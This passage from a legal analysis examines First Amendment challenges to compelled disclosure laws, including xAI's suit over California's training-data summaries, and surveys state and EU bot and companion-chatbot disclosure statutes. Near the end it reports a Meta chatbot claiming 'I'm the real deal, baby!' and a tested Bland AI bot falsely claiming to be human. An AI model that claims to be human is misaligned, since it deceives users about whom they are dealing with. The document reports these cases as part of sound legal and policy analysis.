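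*NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided a few weeks earlier, concerned another California law from 2022. It required online businesses to assess how each service that children were likely to use might harm them, write a report and plan how to reduce the risks. The court applied strict scrutiny because, as Sokhansanj and Arnold quote it, the law made businesses "opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would see harmful content. A company therefore had to judge which lawful material was harmful and act on that judgment. The reports were confidential and went to the attorney general on request, so California could not easily argue that they would help parents choose between services.

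### Labels on parodies, prices and social media

Some of the challenged laws required only a sentence or two of disclosure. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of her voice. California then banned certain deceptive election content and exempted parody only if it carried a label saying it had been manipulated. The label had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video.

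In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of that law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He applied strict scrutiny because political parody is not commercial speech. He said the label would fail even a more lenient test because it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video and obscured the joke, much as the required notices would have overwhelmed the "Choose Life" billboard in *NIFLA*. He left in place a duty to add spoken disclosures to audio-only recordings. In August 2025 he ruled against the statute again. A companion law, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, failed because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts.

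New York had more success with a label on prices. Sellers that use a customer's personal data to set an individual price must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The National Retail Federation argued that the notice would make shoppers suspicious of ordinary discounts. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed its suit in October 2025 under *Zauderer*. He reasoned that the sentence was true whenever the law required it, and that the state had a legitimate reason to tell shoppers how a seller had set the price. He also found that the notice was not controversial just because shoppers might well react badly to it.

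Colorado lost a month later in *NetChoice v. Weiser*. Its law required social media platforms to show users under 18 a notice about the effects of social media on the developing brain and on health. The notice would appear after an hour of use in a day, or at night, and repeat every half hour. Judge William Martínez applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. *Zauderer* did not apply because researchers disagree about how far social media harms young people.

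Similar disputes over warning-label laws in Minnesota, California and New York are now before the courts. California's label attributes its warning to the US Surgeon General, who did issue one, so the state can argue that the label is literally true even if the science is unsettled. The Ninth Circuit accepted literal truth as enough in Berkeley's case, but not in its later cases about cancer warnings. The states can also cite *NIFLA*'s sentence about long-accepted health and safety warnings, though social media warnings are so new that they fit that description poorly.

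### Why xAI must summarise its training data

*xAI v. Bonta* is the only one of these rulings about how AI systems are built. It concerns California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians, including free ones. The law lists twelve topics, including where the data came from, who owned it, how much there was, whether it contained copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic (artificially generated) data. Developers also have to explain how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose and why they cleaned or modified the data.

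xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, asked for a preliminary injunction against California's AI model training disclosure law. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* gives his reasoning at length.

Bernal first treated the summaries as commercial speech, although they do not advertise anything and xAI did not want to publish them. The Ninth Circuit had already extended the category to disclosures that inform people about "actual or potential" transactions. Bernal thought AB 2013 required this kind of disclosure, because the summaries would help people decide whether to use a particular model or trust its output. He added that the First Amendment protects commercial speech partly because such speech serves consumers' interest in the free flow of commercial information.

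In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy*, that interest helped customers defeat a state that was keeping price information from them, whereas Bernal used it to help a state obtain information from a company. A listener-centred defence of bot notices would need this kind of reasoning, but he used it only to decide how strictly to review the law, and California still had to justify the disclosure duty.

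xAI's best objection was that California wanted to influence what its models say. It pointed to a passage in the bill's legislative history about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". If the purpose was to shame developers into changing their models' political slant, the law would look much more like the one in *X Corp.* Bernal found that the passage came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and that nothing in the statute mentioned bias. He gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on certain medical data. Some people might use the summaries to avoid models they thought politically biased, but he considered that a choice customers were entitled to make.

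### *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*

Bernal said he might be inclined to find that the summaries met the *Zauderer* standard, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* almost entirely for misleading advertisements. Training-data summaries seemed to him even further from that setting than other disclosures the Court had reviewed.

This is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's broad reading of *Zauderer* in Berkeley's case, which a trial judge in California has to follow. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, makes this point and asks the appeals court to apply *Zauderer*, the more lenient test. But Bernal's caution has an advantage for the state. If a law passes *Central Hudson*, courts don't need to decide how far *Zauderer*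 reaches, and a later Supreme Court decision narrowing *Zauderer* would do less damage to the ruling.

The usefulness of the summaries was at issue under *Central Hudson*. xAI said it was "far from clear" that its trade secrets were of any value to consumers. Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He relied on common sense and cited no evidence that anyone had used such a summary to choose a model.

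Bernal left the main questions open. With more evidence, xAI might show that high-level summaries are of little use, or that California demanded more detail than it needed. The state might also have to show that its interest went beyond satisfying consumers' curiosity. Bernal wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning. xAI had also argued that the law was too vague because it didn't define terms such as "dataset." Bernal thought the company appeared to understand that word well enough, but he left room for better evidence on that claim too.

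The disclosures companies have posted so far weaken arguments on both sides. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) describes OpenAI's as listing broad sources such as public material, data from partners and information from users. xAI's disclosure lists similarly broad categories. Summaries this general are unlikely to reveal much to a competitor, which weakens xAI's trade-secret complaint, but they may also tell customers too little to affect their choices, which weakens California's claim that the law helps them. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful but place a heavier burden on developers.

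### The appeal and the climate ruling

xAI appealed, and three Ninth Circuit judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The duty remains in force, and Bernal has paused his part of the case until they rule. Their decision will concern only whether xAI should get temporary relief, but the reasons they give could affect every AI transparency law in the western states.

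On appeal, xAI is asking for strict scrutiny. It says California is forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok, and that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. California compares the summaries to other factual information about products and says xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief in which the institute argues for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

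Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology likens AB 2013's data summaries to ingredient labels, a comparison xAI itself made when arguing that its data deserved trade secret protection. In answer to xAI's comparison with *X Corp.*, the group says that AB 2013 lets developers describe their data in their own words, whereas the moderation law made platforms discuss categories the state had chosen. This distinction is mostly right, but two of the twelve topics cover the purposes of datasets and of data cleaning. A developer who filters out material it considers extremist could struggle to explain why without taking a position on what counts as extremism. The group's reply that there is no controversy about why developers clean data is too confident.

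The judges hearing xAI's case also have a new precedent to consider. On 9 November, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, another Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws from 2023. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other would have required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on how climate change threatens their finances.

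A Ninth Circuit panel allowed California to require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority treated the reports as commercial speech because they contained facts about a company's own operations and could affect investors' decisions. The law did not require companies to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The reporting requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, so the panel did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied. The state's evidence included studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent.

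California also argued that the reports would prevent companies from misleading consumers about their environmental record, but this argument was less successful. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the panel found no proof in the court record that companies discussing climate change routinely misled anyone. The disclosure duty survived because the state had two other interests. A state that defended a disclosure law only as a way to prevent deception might lose if it also lacked such proof.

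The panel blocked the duty to report emissions from elsewhere in a company's supply chain, reasoning that those emissions depended on other people's actions and were too remote from investors' decisions. It also blocked the reports on financial risk, which would have required a company to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to say how climate change should influence its plans. The panel regarded these as judgements on a politically contested subject.

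Most of this helps California against xAI, since the data a developer trains on is a fact about how it makes its product. xAI could reply that much of the data came from other people, and compare it to supply-chain emissions. The comparison is weak, because a developer chooses its datasets and can usually say where it got them, while a manufacturer may have to estimate a supplier's emissions from industry averages. California's lack of evidence may matter more. It could point to measured effects in the climate case, but so far has nothing similar for training-data summaries. The climate ruling also may not be final, because one of the three judges partly dissented and WilmerHale expects the losing side to seek further review.

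### The petition at the Supreme Court

Bernal relied partly on the Ninth Circuit's decision in the Oregon drug-price case, the subject of petition No. 25-1018 at the Supreme Court. xAI filed its brief there in March 2026. Oregon had initially waived its right to respond, but the justices requested a response four days after xAI's filing, according to the petition's docket (*Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, 2026). The timing does not prove that the brief prompted the request. In June, the justices asked for the federal government's views, which delayed a decision on the petition.

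In *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), xAI argues that the Ninth Circuit has misunderstood commercial speech. When a company advertises, the state may sometimes restrict the advertisement or require it to include facts that keep it from misleading people. But if the company is saying nothing, xAI contends, there is no commercial speech to regulate, so a state that dictates what the company must say is compelling speech and should face strict scrutiny.

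xAI concedes that consumers may want to know how it trains its models. Its answer is that a company has a First Amendment right to keep quiet about such things, partly because its silence is worth money. It warns that states could otherwise make Hermès explain its handbag prices or Goldman Sachs report how many hours its junior bankers work. It also quotes Brett Kavanaugh, who worried about unlimited disclosure duties in a concurrence in the 2014 meat-label case. Kavanaugh is now one of the justices who will decide whether to hear the petition, although he agreed in that case that the government could require the labels.

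California's Ninth Circuit brief quotes the legal scholar Robert Post, who wrote in 2000 that disclosure duties are acceptable in commerce because "the autonomy of speakers is not at stake". Post's view matches the reasoning in *Zauderer*, so xAI has to show that its interest in silence is more than minimal. Its evidence is mainly commercial, and trade-secret law already protects some of that interest. The petition separately raises the question of whether companies in highly regulated industries can claim compensation when a state makes them reveal trade secrets.

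If the Supreme Court accepted xAI's argument, laws that require stand-alone reports would be the most vulnerable. Duties that apply while a company is already selling something would be safer, including the insurer's bot notice, which appears while the chatbot is talking to a customer. The notice could still be challenged under the narrow reading of *Zauderer*, which xAI's brief also supports.

### Facts, judgements and what listeners need

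States have usually won when they required companies to disclose facts about their own products or operations, as with New York's price notice and the emissions reports. They have usually lost when they required companies to judge something people disagree about, as with the reports on misinformation, harm to children and climate risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to a product and avoid making businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

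All three decisions that left a disclosure duty in force relied on listeners' needs. Rakoff cited what shoppers should know, Bernal what AI users might want to compare, and the climate panel what investors lacked. In the cases that states lost, a similar benefit to the audience was not enough. The trial judge in *X Corp.* had upheld the moderation-report requirement because the reports would help people choose a platform. The appeals court did not dispute that they might, but it applied strict scrutiny. Listener interests therefore help a state mainly after a court has decided that the speech is commercial.

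Bernal's ruling goes a little further because it relies on the information's value to consumers twice, first to help classify the summaries as commercial speech and then as the state's reason for requiring them. If every fact that might interest a buyer passed both steps, there would be no good answer to Forrest's question about limits. Courts can set limits by requiring evidence that the information is useful, as the climate panel did, and by rejecting vague or excessive duties.

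Three of the rulings do not fit a simple division between facts and judgements. California could not require companies to disclose supply-chain emissions, even though these are quantities, however hard to measure. The Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's law making drug companies explain why they raised prices, although such an explanation is closer to a judgement. Kohls won even though he had only to state a fact about how he had made his video.

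The result in *Kohls* matters most for persuasive AI because the label there was close to a bot notice. The label failed partly because of its size, and a smaller one would have had a better chance. But California had to meet the strictest test to make a political satirist tell viewers about his algorithm, while New York had to meet only the most lenient one to make a shop tell customers about its own. A legislature that wants the same notice on an insurance pitch and an automated political message should expect to defend it under both tests.

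## What the bot disclosure statutes require

California's SB 1001, in force since 1 July 2019, applies to automated sales pitches and political messages. It forbids one particular kind of deception but does not require bots to identify themselves, and most of the chatbots people use today fall outside it.

### California's law against deceptive bots

The ban in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) is one long sentence, and the state must prove every part of it.

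The statute applies only if there is a bot, which it defines as an "automated online account" whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". This definition fits a fake Twitter profile well, but a chat window on a company's own website, like the insurer's, is not obviously an "account". The statute also counts corporations as persons, so the insurer could argue that a pitch its staff designed is the result of a person, namely the insurer. A judge might well reject that argument, because it would exempt almost every company's bot. An account whose owner writes or approves each post is probably not a bot.

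The law also covers a bot only if it communicates with someone in California through a public-facing website or app. It does not cover a synthetic voice on an ordinary telephone call, although an older California rule covers some of those calls. That rule requires callers who use automatic dialling devices to have a live person introduce the recording and say if its voice is artificial, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025).

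The person using the bot must intend to mislead someone "about its artificial identity", and must do so for the purpose of "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication". The second requirement is much harder to prove. Suppose the insurer calls its chatbot Emma, gives it a photograph of a woman and hopes customers will take it for a human agent. If everything the chatbot tells them about the policy is true, the insurer has deceived them about who is talking but apparently not about the content. The state could reply that advice from "Emma" implies a human's judgement, so the false identity makes the content deceptive too. But that reading would make the requirement about content almost redundant, and courts usually avoid such readings.

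Finally, the deception must aim either to get someone to buy or sell goods or services, or to sway how someone votes. The statute therefore does not cover a companion chatbot that claims to be human so that a lonely user will keep talking, unless it is also selling something. It also does not cover an automated account that argues about a war when the argument is unconnected to any election. The insurer may have a technical defence, because SB 1001 does not define "goods" or "services", and in *Fairbanks v. Superior Court* (2009) the California Supreme Court held that life insurance was neither under another of the state's consumer statutes.

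The ban makes someone who uses a deceptive bot just as liable on a small website as on a large social network. The statute defines "online platform" as a website or app with at least 10 million American visitors a month, but it uses the term only in a clause that exempts web hosts and other companies that provide services to those platforms.

Under SB 1001, a person who discloses that a bot is a bot is not liable. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot interacts with. Disclosure is a defence rather than a duty, so a company that isn't trying to deceive anyone doesn't have to disclose. A company that has disclosed doesn't violate the statute even if its bot then lies about the product, though fraud and advertising law would still apply.

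Most ordinary chatbots therefore fall outside the law. The maker of a general assistant such as ChatGPT is not usually trying to pass it off as human, and a retailer's parcel-tracking bot isn't meant to sell anything. Emma, the insurer's bot, comes closer to being covered, but the insurer probably doesn't break the law if the bot's pitch is accurate.

SB 1001 contains no penalty of its own. The law firm Perkins Coie (2019) notes that the statute gives individuals no right to sue, but that the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law. Courts can also order a business to stop an unfair practice and give people their money back, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2018).

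The bill's author, Senator Robert Hertzberg, wanted people to know when an account was automated so they could "judge the content accordingly", according to a statement quoted by the legal services company Epiq. A Senate analysis also raised concerns about bots that make opinions or products look more popular than they are. ABTL (2019), a trial lawyers' association, reports that the analysis cited Russian agents who had posted more than 131,000 messages on Twitter. Both concerns, much like Justice Powell's in his *Bellotti* footnote, are about how an audience weighs a message.

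### The bill that would have dropped the need for intent

In 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson proposed a much broader rule for California. Her bill, AB 410, would have applied to anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously. As the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) summarises it, that person would have had to make sure the bot did three things:

- tell people when it first communicated with them that it was a bot and not a human being;
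- answer truthfully if they asked;
- refrain from trying to mislead them about what it was.

None of these duties depended on a sale, an election or an intention to deceive. The bill also covered any "account or application", which would have removed the doubt about whether chat windows were included. But the bill applied only if a reasonable person could believe the bot was human and if substantially all of the bot's output came from generative AI. The new definition would therefore apparently have excluded the simple scripted accounts that had worried legislators in 2018.

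The committee's analysis shows why intent had become an awkward test. It quotes a WIRED report on chatbots that Meta modelled on celebrities. When a reporter asked one of them, a chef called Max, whether it was an AI, it answered, "I'm the real deal, baby!" Meta had put a notice in the chat that AI generated the messages. Under SB 1001, Meta could have pointed to that notice and to the absence of any sale or vote. AB 410 would also have made Meta responsible for the false answer, whether or not anyone at the company had wanted Max to give it.

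Wilson accepted amendments that, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, exempted bots with some human oversight and bots that obviously aren't human, such as cartoon characters in video games. Microsoft supported the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that requiring a notice from every bot, including harmless ones, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The attorney general and local government lawyers could have sought a court order and $1,000 per violation, but individuals could not have sued.

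The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) then warned that the new penalty might lead to more lawsuits and raise the courts' costs. The committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, keeping it from a vote of the full Senate, according to the status line on the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025). The bill was still held in committee in late August 2026. The session ended on 31 August, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so SB 1001 keeps its 2018 wording.

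### Notices in trade

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), five states passed laws specifically about chatbots in 2025: California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah.

Maine's law, LD 1727, is the simplest. It covers anyone who uses a chatbot in trade with consumers. If the chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing that she is dealing with a human, the business must tell her clearly that she is not. Failing to do so is an unfair trade practice. In Maine, the insurer would have to disclose that Emma is not human even if its pitch was accurate and nobody at the company meant to fool anyone.

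Utah had already taken a different approach in its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which it amended a year later. A business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction has to say so only if the customer clearly asks. People who work in certain licensed occupations, such as therapists, must disclose this without being asked in "high-risk" conversations, for instance when the AI gives personal medical advice. A business can protect itself by having the AI identify itself at the start and throughout the conversation. A separate 2025 law, HB 452, requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before the first use, when someone returns after more than a week, and whenever a user asks.

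Requiring disclosure only when someone asks is a light burden, and it helps people who care enough to ask. It does much less for a customer who is completely convinced that Emma is human, because that customer has no reason to ask.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This applies even if the system isn't selling anything and nobody asks whether it is AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. A provider can leave it out if the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances.

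Article 50 places this duty on the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, whereas Maine's law applies to the business using it. If the insurer bought Emma from a software company, that company would have to build in the notice for European customers, while the insurer would be responsible for notifying customers in Maine.

### Companion chatbots and repeated reminders

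New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship, partly by remembering what users have told them and asking personal questions. At the beginning of a conversation, the operator must tell the user that she is not communicating with a human, though it need not do so more than once a day. It must then repeat the notice at least every three hours while the conversation continues. These duties apply even when the user already knows this, for example because she chose the companion for being software.

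California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires less for adults. Under the California Legislature's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, the operator must give a notice only if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". An earlier draft required a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours. The final law kept the three-hour reminder only for users the operator knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest taking a break. Operators must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is a judgement about the product, whereas the bot notice only states what the user is talking to.

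The law firm ZwillGen describes SB 243's notice as a common requirement that mimics rules in Colorado, Utah, Maine and the EU. Maine's law is very similar, but Utah's general rule differs considerably because it requires disclosure only when the customer asks.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. This definition can cover some general-purpose chatbots that nobody sells as companions, as *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out. But the law excludes chatbots used only for customer service or business operations, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure* (2025). SB 243 would probably not require a notice for Emma, however human it seemed.

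California has since rewritten the part of SB 243 that protects children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 in September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong explain that it replaces SB 243's AI notice and break reminder for minors with broader duties, most of which take effect on 1 July 2027. Operators will have to assess risks to children before releasing a chatbot and switch off its memory of past conversations by default. They must also either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. California now relies less on reminding children that they are talking to software and more on changing how the software behaves. For adults, SB 243 still requires a notice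 when a reasonable person would be misled.

Two more companion laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's HB 2225 requires reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) notes that the Washington law also goes further than any other state's by requiring operators to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. For minors, it also restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" such as mimicking a romantic relationship. Oregon's SB 1546 requires a notice that the chatbot is not human and, for minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break. Both states let individuals sue, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

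New York will add its own prohibition on the same day. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that a law signed in October 2026 bars developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human with minors, one of a dozen "unsafe" features it outlaws. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the attorney general can sue and that a violation could lead to damages, the shutdown of the chatbot or the destruction of data.

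The table leaves out the newer children's laws in California and New York, which mostly regulate how chatbots behave.

| Law | Who is bound | What triggers the notice | Timing or form | Who enforces | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Anyone using a bot deceptively to sell or to influence a vote | No duty; a notice is a defence | Clear and conspicuous | Attorney general | Up to $2,500 per violation; court orders |
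| Utah's 2024 act, as amended | Businesses using generative AI with consumers; some licensed occupations | A clear question from the customer; a high-risk conversation in a licensed occupation | When asked; at the start in licensed occupations | Division of Consumer Protection | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine LD 1727 | Anyone using a chatbot in trade with consumers | A reasonable consumer could take it for a human | Clear and conspicuous | Attorney general; harmed consumers | Remedies for unfair trade practices |
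| New York's AI companion law | Operators of AI companions | Any conversation | At the start, at most once a day; then every three hours | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A reasonable person would be misled, or the operator knows the user is a minor | Clear and conspicuous; every three hours for known minors | Injured users | At least $1,000 in damages; court orders; legal fees |
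| Washington HB 2225 (from 2027) | Operators of companion chatbots | Conversation with a companion chatbot | Every three hours; hourly for minors | Individuals can sue | Damages |
| Oregon SB 1546 (from 2027) | Operators of companion chatbots | Conversation with a companion chatbot | Clear notice; break reminder every three hours for minors | Individuals can sue | $1,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | Any interaction, unless the AI is obvious | Clear, by the first interaction | National authorities | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

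### How many states have legislated

At least twelve states have companion-chatbot laws. New York and California passed theirs in 2025, and ten more followed in 2026: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Tobey and colleagues found that only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect at the beginning of September 2026. The other nine take effect in 2027. Pennsylvania's House passed a companion-chatbot bill in September (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness*, 2026).

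Counting every law written specifically for chatbots gives a higher total because it adds Maine's trade rule and the laws on mental-health chatbots. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, listed 16 such laws in 15 states in late August. The newer children's laws in California and New York bring the total to at least 18, still in 15 states. SB 1001 and Utah's 2024 act aren't on the list. The tracker also counted 98 bills under discussion in 34 states in August, and by November the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed about 126 in 37 states.

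All twelve companion laws require operators to disclose that users are talking to AI, but they differ on how often. Gluck and Fryc list Colorado, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island as requiring a reminder every three hours for all users. Connecticut, Georgia and Washington add hourly reminders for minors. Idaho and Nebraska require three-hour reminders only for minors, while Hawaii requires hourly ones for them. An operator that wanted one nationwide setting could remind everyone hourly, but adults would then get more reminders than any of these states requires.

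The laws also cover different products. Most apply only to chatbots that have human-like features and can sustain a relationship. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska share wording that covers any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" (quoted in Tobey et al.). Every law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions.

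### From the speaker's intent to the listener's belief

Liability under SB 1001 depends on what the person using the bot intended. Maine's law and SB 243's notice for adults apply a different test, based on what a reasonable person interacting with the bot would believe. New York requires reminders regardless of intent or belief. Legislators have moved from punishing deceptive speakers to informing listeners.

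One practical reason for the change is that a generative model can claim to be human without anyone having told it to, so a prosecutor may find no deceptive intent. Testing what a reasonable listener would believe avoids that problem. But a law that ignores both intent and confusion also requires notices for people who already know they are talking to software, which makes it harder to defend as a way to prevent deception.

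The listener interests behind these laws have also changed. Hertzberg wanted people to be able to judge a message by its source. Wilson said Californians had "a right to know who—or what—they are interacting with", whether or not anyone was trying to persuade them. In constitutional terms, this "right" is a listener interest. Maine's legislature wanted to keep consumers from being misled in trade, and Utah placed its general rule among its consumer protection laws. The EU's lawmakers cited the risk of "impersonation or deception".

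The main interest behind disclosure laws for companion chatbots is the user's safety. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis prepared before the Assembly's vote, describes the bill's aim as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in how chatbots respond to talk of suicide. New York combined its reminders with a duty to detect suicidal users and refer them to help, and Washington combined its reminders with limits on techniques that keep minors attached to a chatbot. The notice in these laws is meant to keep users from becoming too attached to the chatbot, rather than to help them decide whether to believe a sales pitch.

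This change of purpose leaves gaps in the coverage of commercial and political persuasion. The laws with the strictest notice duties mostly exempt business chatbots, so Emma could sell policies in New York without giving any reminders under the companion law. In California, an accurate pitch would probably fall outside both SB 1001 and SB 243. Maine's law would require a notice from Emma, but it covers only trade, so it would not apply to a chatbot that urged the same customer to vote against a public insurance scheme. Of the laws in the table, only SB 1001 mentions elections, and it requires proof of intent to deceive.

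## How the bot disclosure statutes have been enforced

There is no known public action or private suit under California's SB 1001, which has been in force since July 2019. Web searches covered attorney general announcements, court opinions, private complaints and scholarship, but not court dockets, so they could have missed a complaint that was filed and quickly settled. Legislators don't seem to have known of a case either. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited no action under SB 1001 in its analysis of AB 410, the failed 2025 bill to broaden the statute.

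In 2019, the advertiser dotStrategy sued Twitter over bots under California's general Unfair Competition Law, not the state's bot disclosure statute. It said Twitter had promised to charge it only when "people" interacted with its promoted posts, but had billed it for interactions by bots. The judge let that part of the case continue, according to Docket Alarm's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. The dispute was about advertising charges, not about a bot persuading someone to buy something or vote a certain way.

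### Why nobody seems to have used SB 1001

SB 1001 does not assign anyone to enforce it. *People v. Robots* (Stricke, 2020) reports that most criticism of the statute concerns this gap, and describes how it could be enforced through the Unfair Competition Law and fraud claims. The attorney general can use this approach to seek penalties, and private plaintiffs can also try it. *No Bots About It* (Anscombe, Sheridan and Brooks) predicted that class-action lawyers would do so, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice.

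However, a private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property, and can recover only what the business took from her. A customer who bought a policy because she thought Emma was human might qualify. A voter whom a bot persuaded to oppose a ballot measure has lost no money or property that a court could return. ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* adds that voters would struggle to prove that they relied on the bot.

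A court is also unlikely to find an unwritten private right of action in SB 1001 itself. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court looked for evidence that legislators had intended to let individuals sue, and ABTL finds none in the history of SB 1001. The only enforcement forecast came from an Assembly committee, which expected the state's Department of Justice to spend tens of thousands of dollars investigating and prosecuting violations, not enough to pay one full-time lawyer for a year.

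The lack of cases is probably due more to the need to prove intent than to the lack of a designated enforcer, since the attorney general has always been able to sue. DLA Piper (2026) notes that consumer-protection enforcers typically don't have to prove intent when they pursue deceptive commercial conduct. Under California's general law, the test is whether a business practice is likely to deceive the public. A prosecutor who found the insurer presenting Emma as a human agent would therefore have an easier case under that law than under SB 1001.

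Bots are also hard to find. The original 2018 bill would have required online platforms to take reports of undisclosed bots, respond quickly and send the attorney general regular summaries, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis that April. Legislators dropped those duties, which would have given the state its best source of leads. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later cited research in which most of 1,000 participants could not tell human posts from a bot's. The same researchers easily created AI-run accounts that platforms neither detected nor removed. Estimates of bots' share of Twitter accounts in 2022 ranged from 25 to 68 per cent, according to the Assembly committee.

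If the bot's owner is anonymous, a plaintiff also needs a subpoena to learn whom to sue, and the First Amendment limits when courts will unmask anonymous speakers. These obstacles would not protect the insurer, whose chatbot is on its own website. They matter much more for political accounts, which were the main worry in 2018.

AB 410 would have removed some of these obstacles, but the state's Department of Justice apparently did not expect to bring many cases under it, since it told the California Senate Committee on Appropriations that the bill would not significantly affect its workload. The department may have become more ambitious since then. In late 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", as Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

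### What the missing cases leave unknown

The absence of a known case in more than seven years might mean that businesses obey the law, since labeling a bot takes little effort. The Assembly committee found that Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama told users they were AI before a conversation began. But SB 1001 mostly doesn't cover those assistants, so their labels are little evidence of whether the people it was written for comply.

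Some evidence suggests that concealment is easy. The committee described a test of a Bland AI customer-service bot in a mock call from a dermatologist's office. The testers had little trouble getting the bot to claim falsely that it was human, and it told them that the patient "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent". If a business used such a bot on real customers, the ones it fooled would have no reason to complain. Counting lawsuits therefore can't show whether businesses follow the law or break it without getting caught. An investigator could learn more by opening a few hundred sales chats and asking in each whether the agent was human.

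No known ruling has decided whether SB 1001 is constitutional, and companies have had little reason to seek one. A business worried about the statute can add a label. To challenge the statute in federal court before being sued, a company must usually show a credible threat of enforcement, which is difficult when the state has never enforced it. xAI's challenge to California's training-data law was different because that law required the company to publish information.

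The lack of cases could hurt California if somebody challenges a bot disclosure law. The state might lack proof of deception, as it did in *NIFLA* and the recent climate case. Testimony from customers who bought something because they mistook a bot for a person would supply that kind of proof, but SB 1001 has apparently produced none.

### The newer laws

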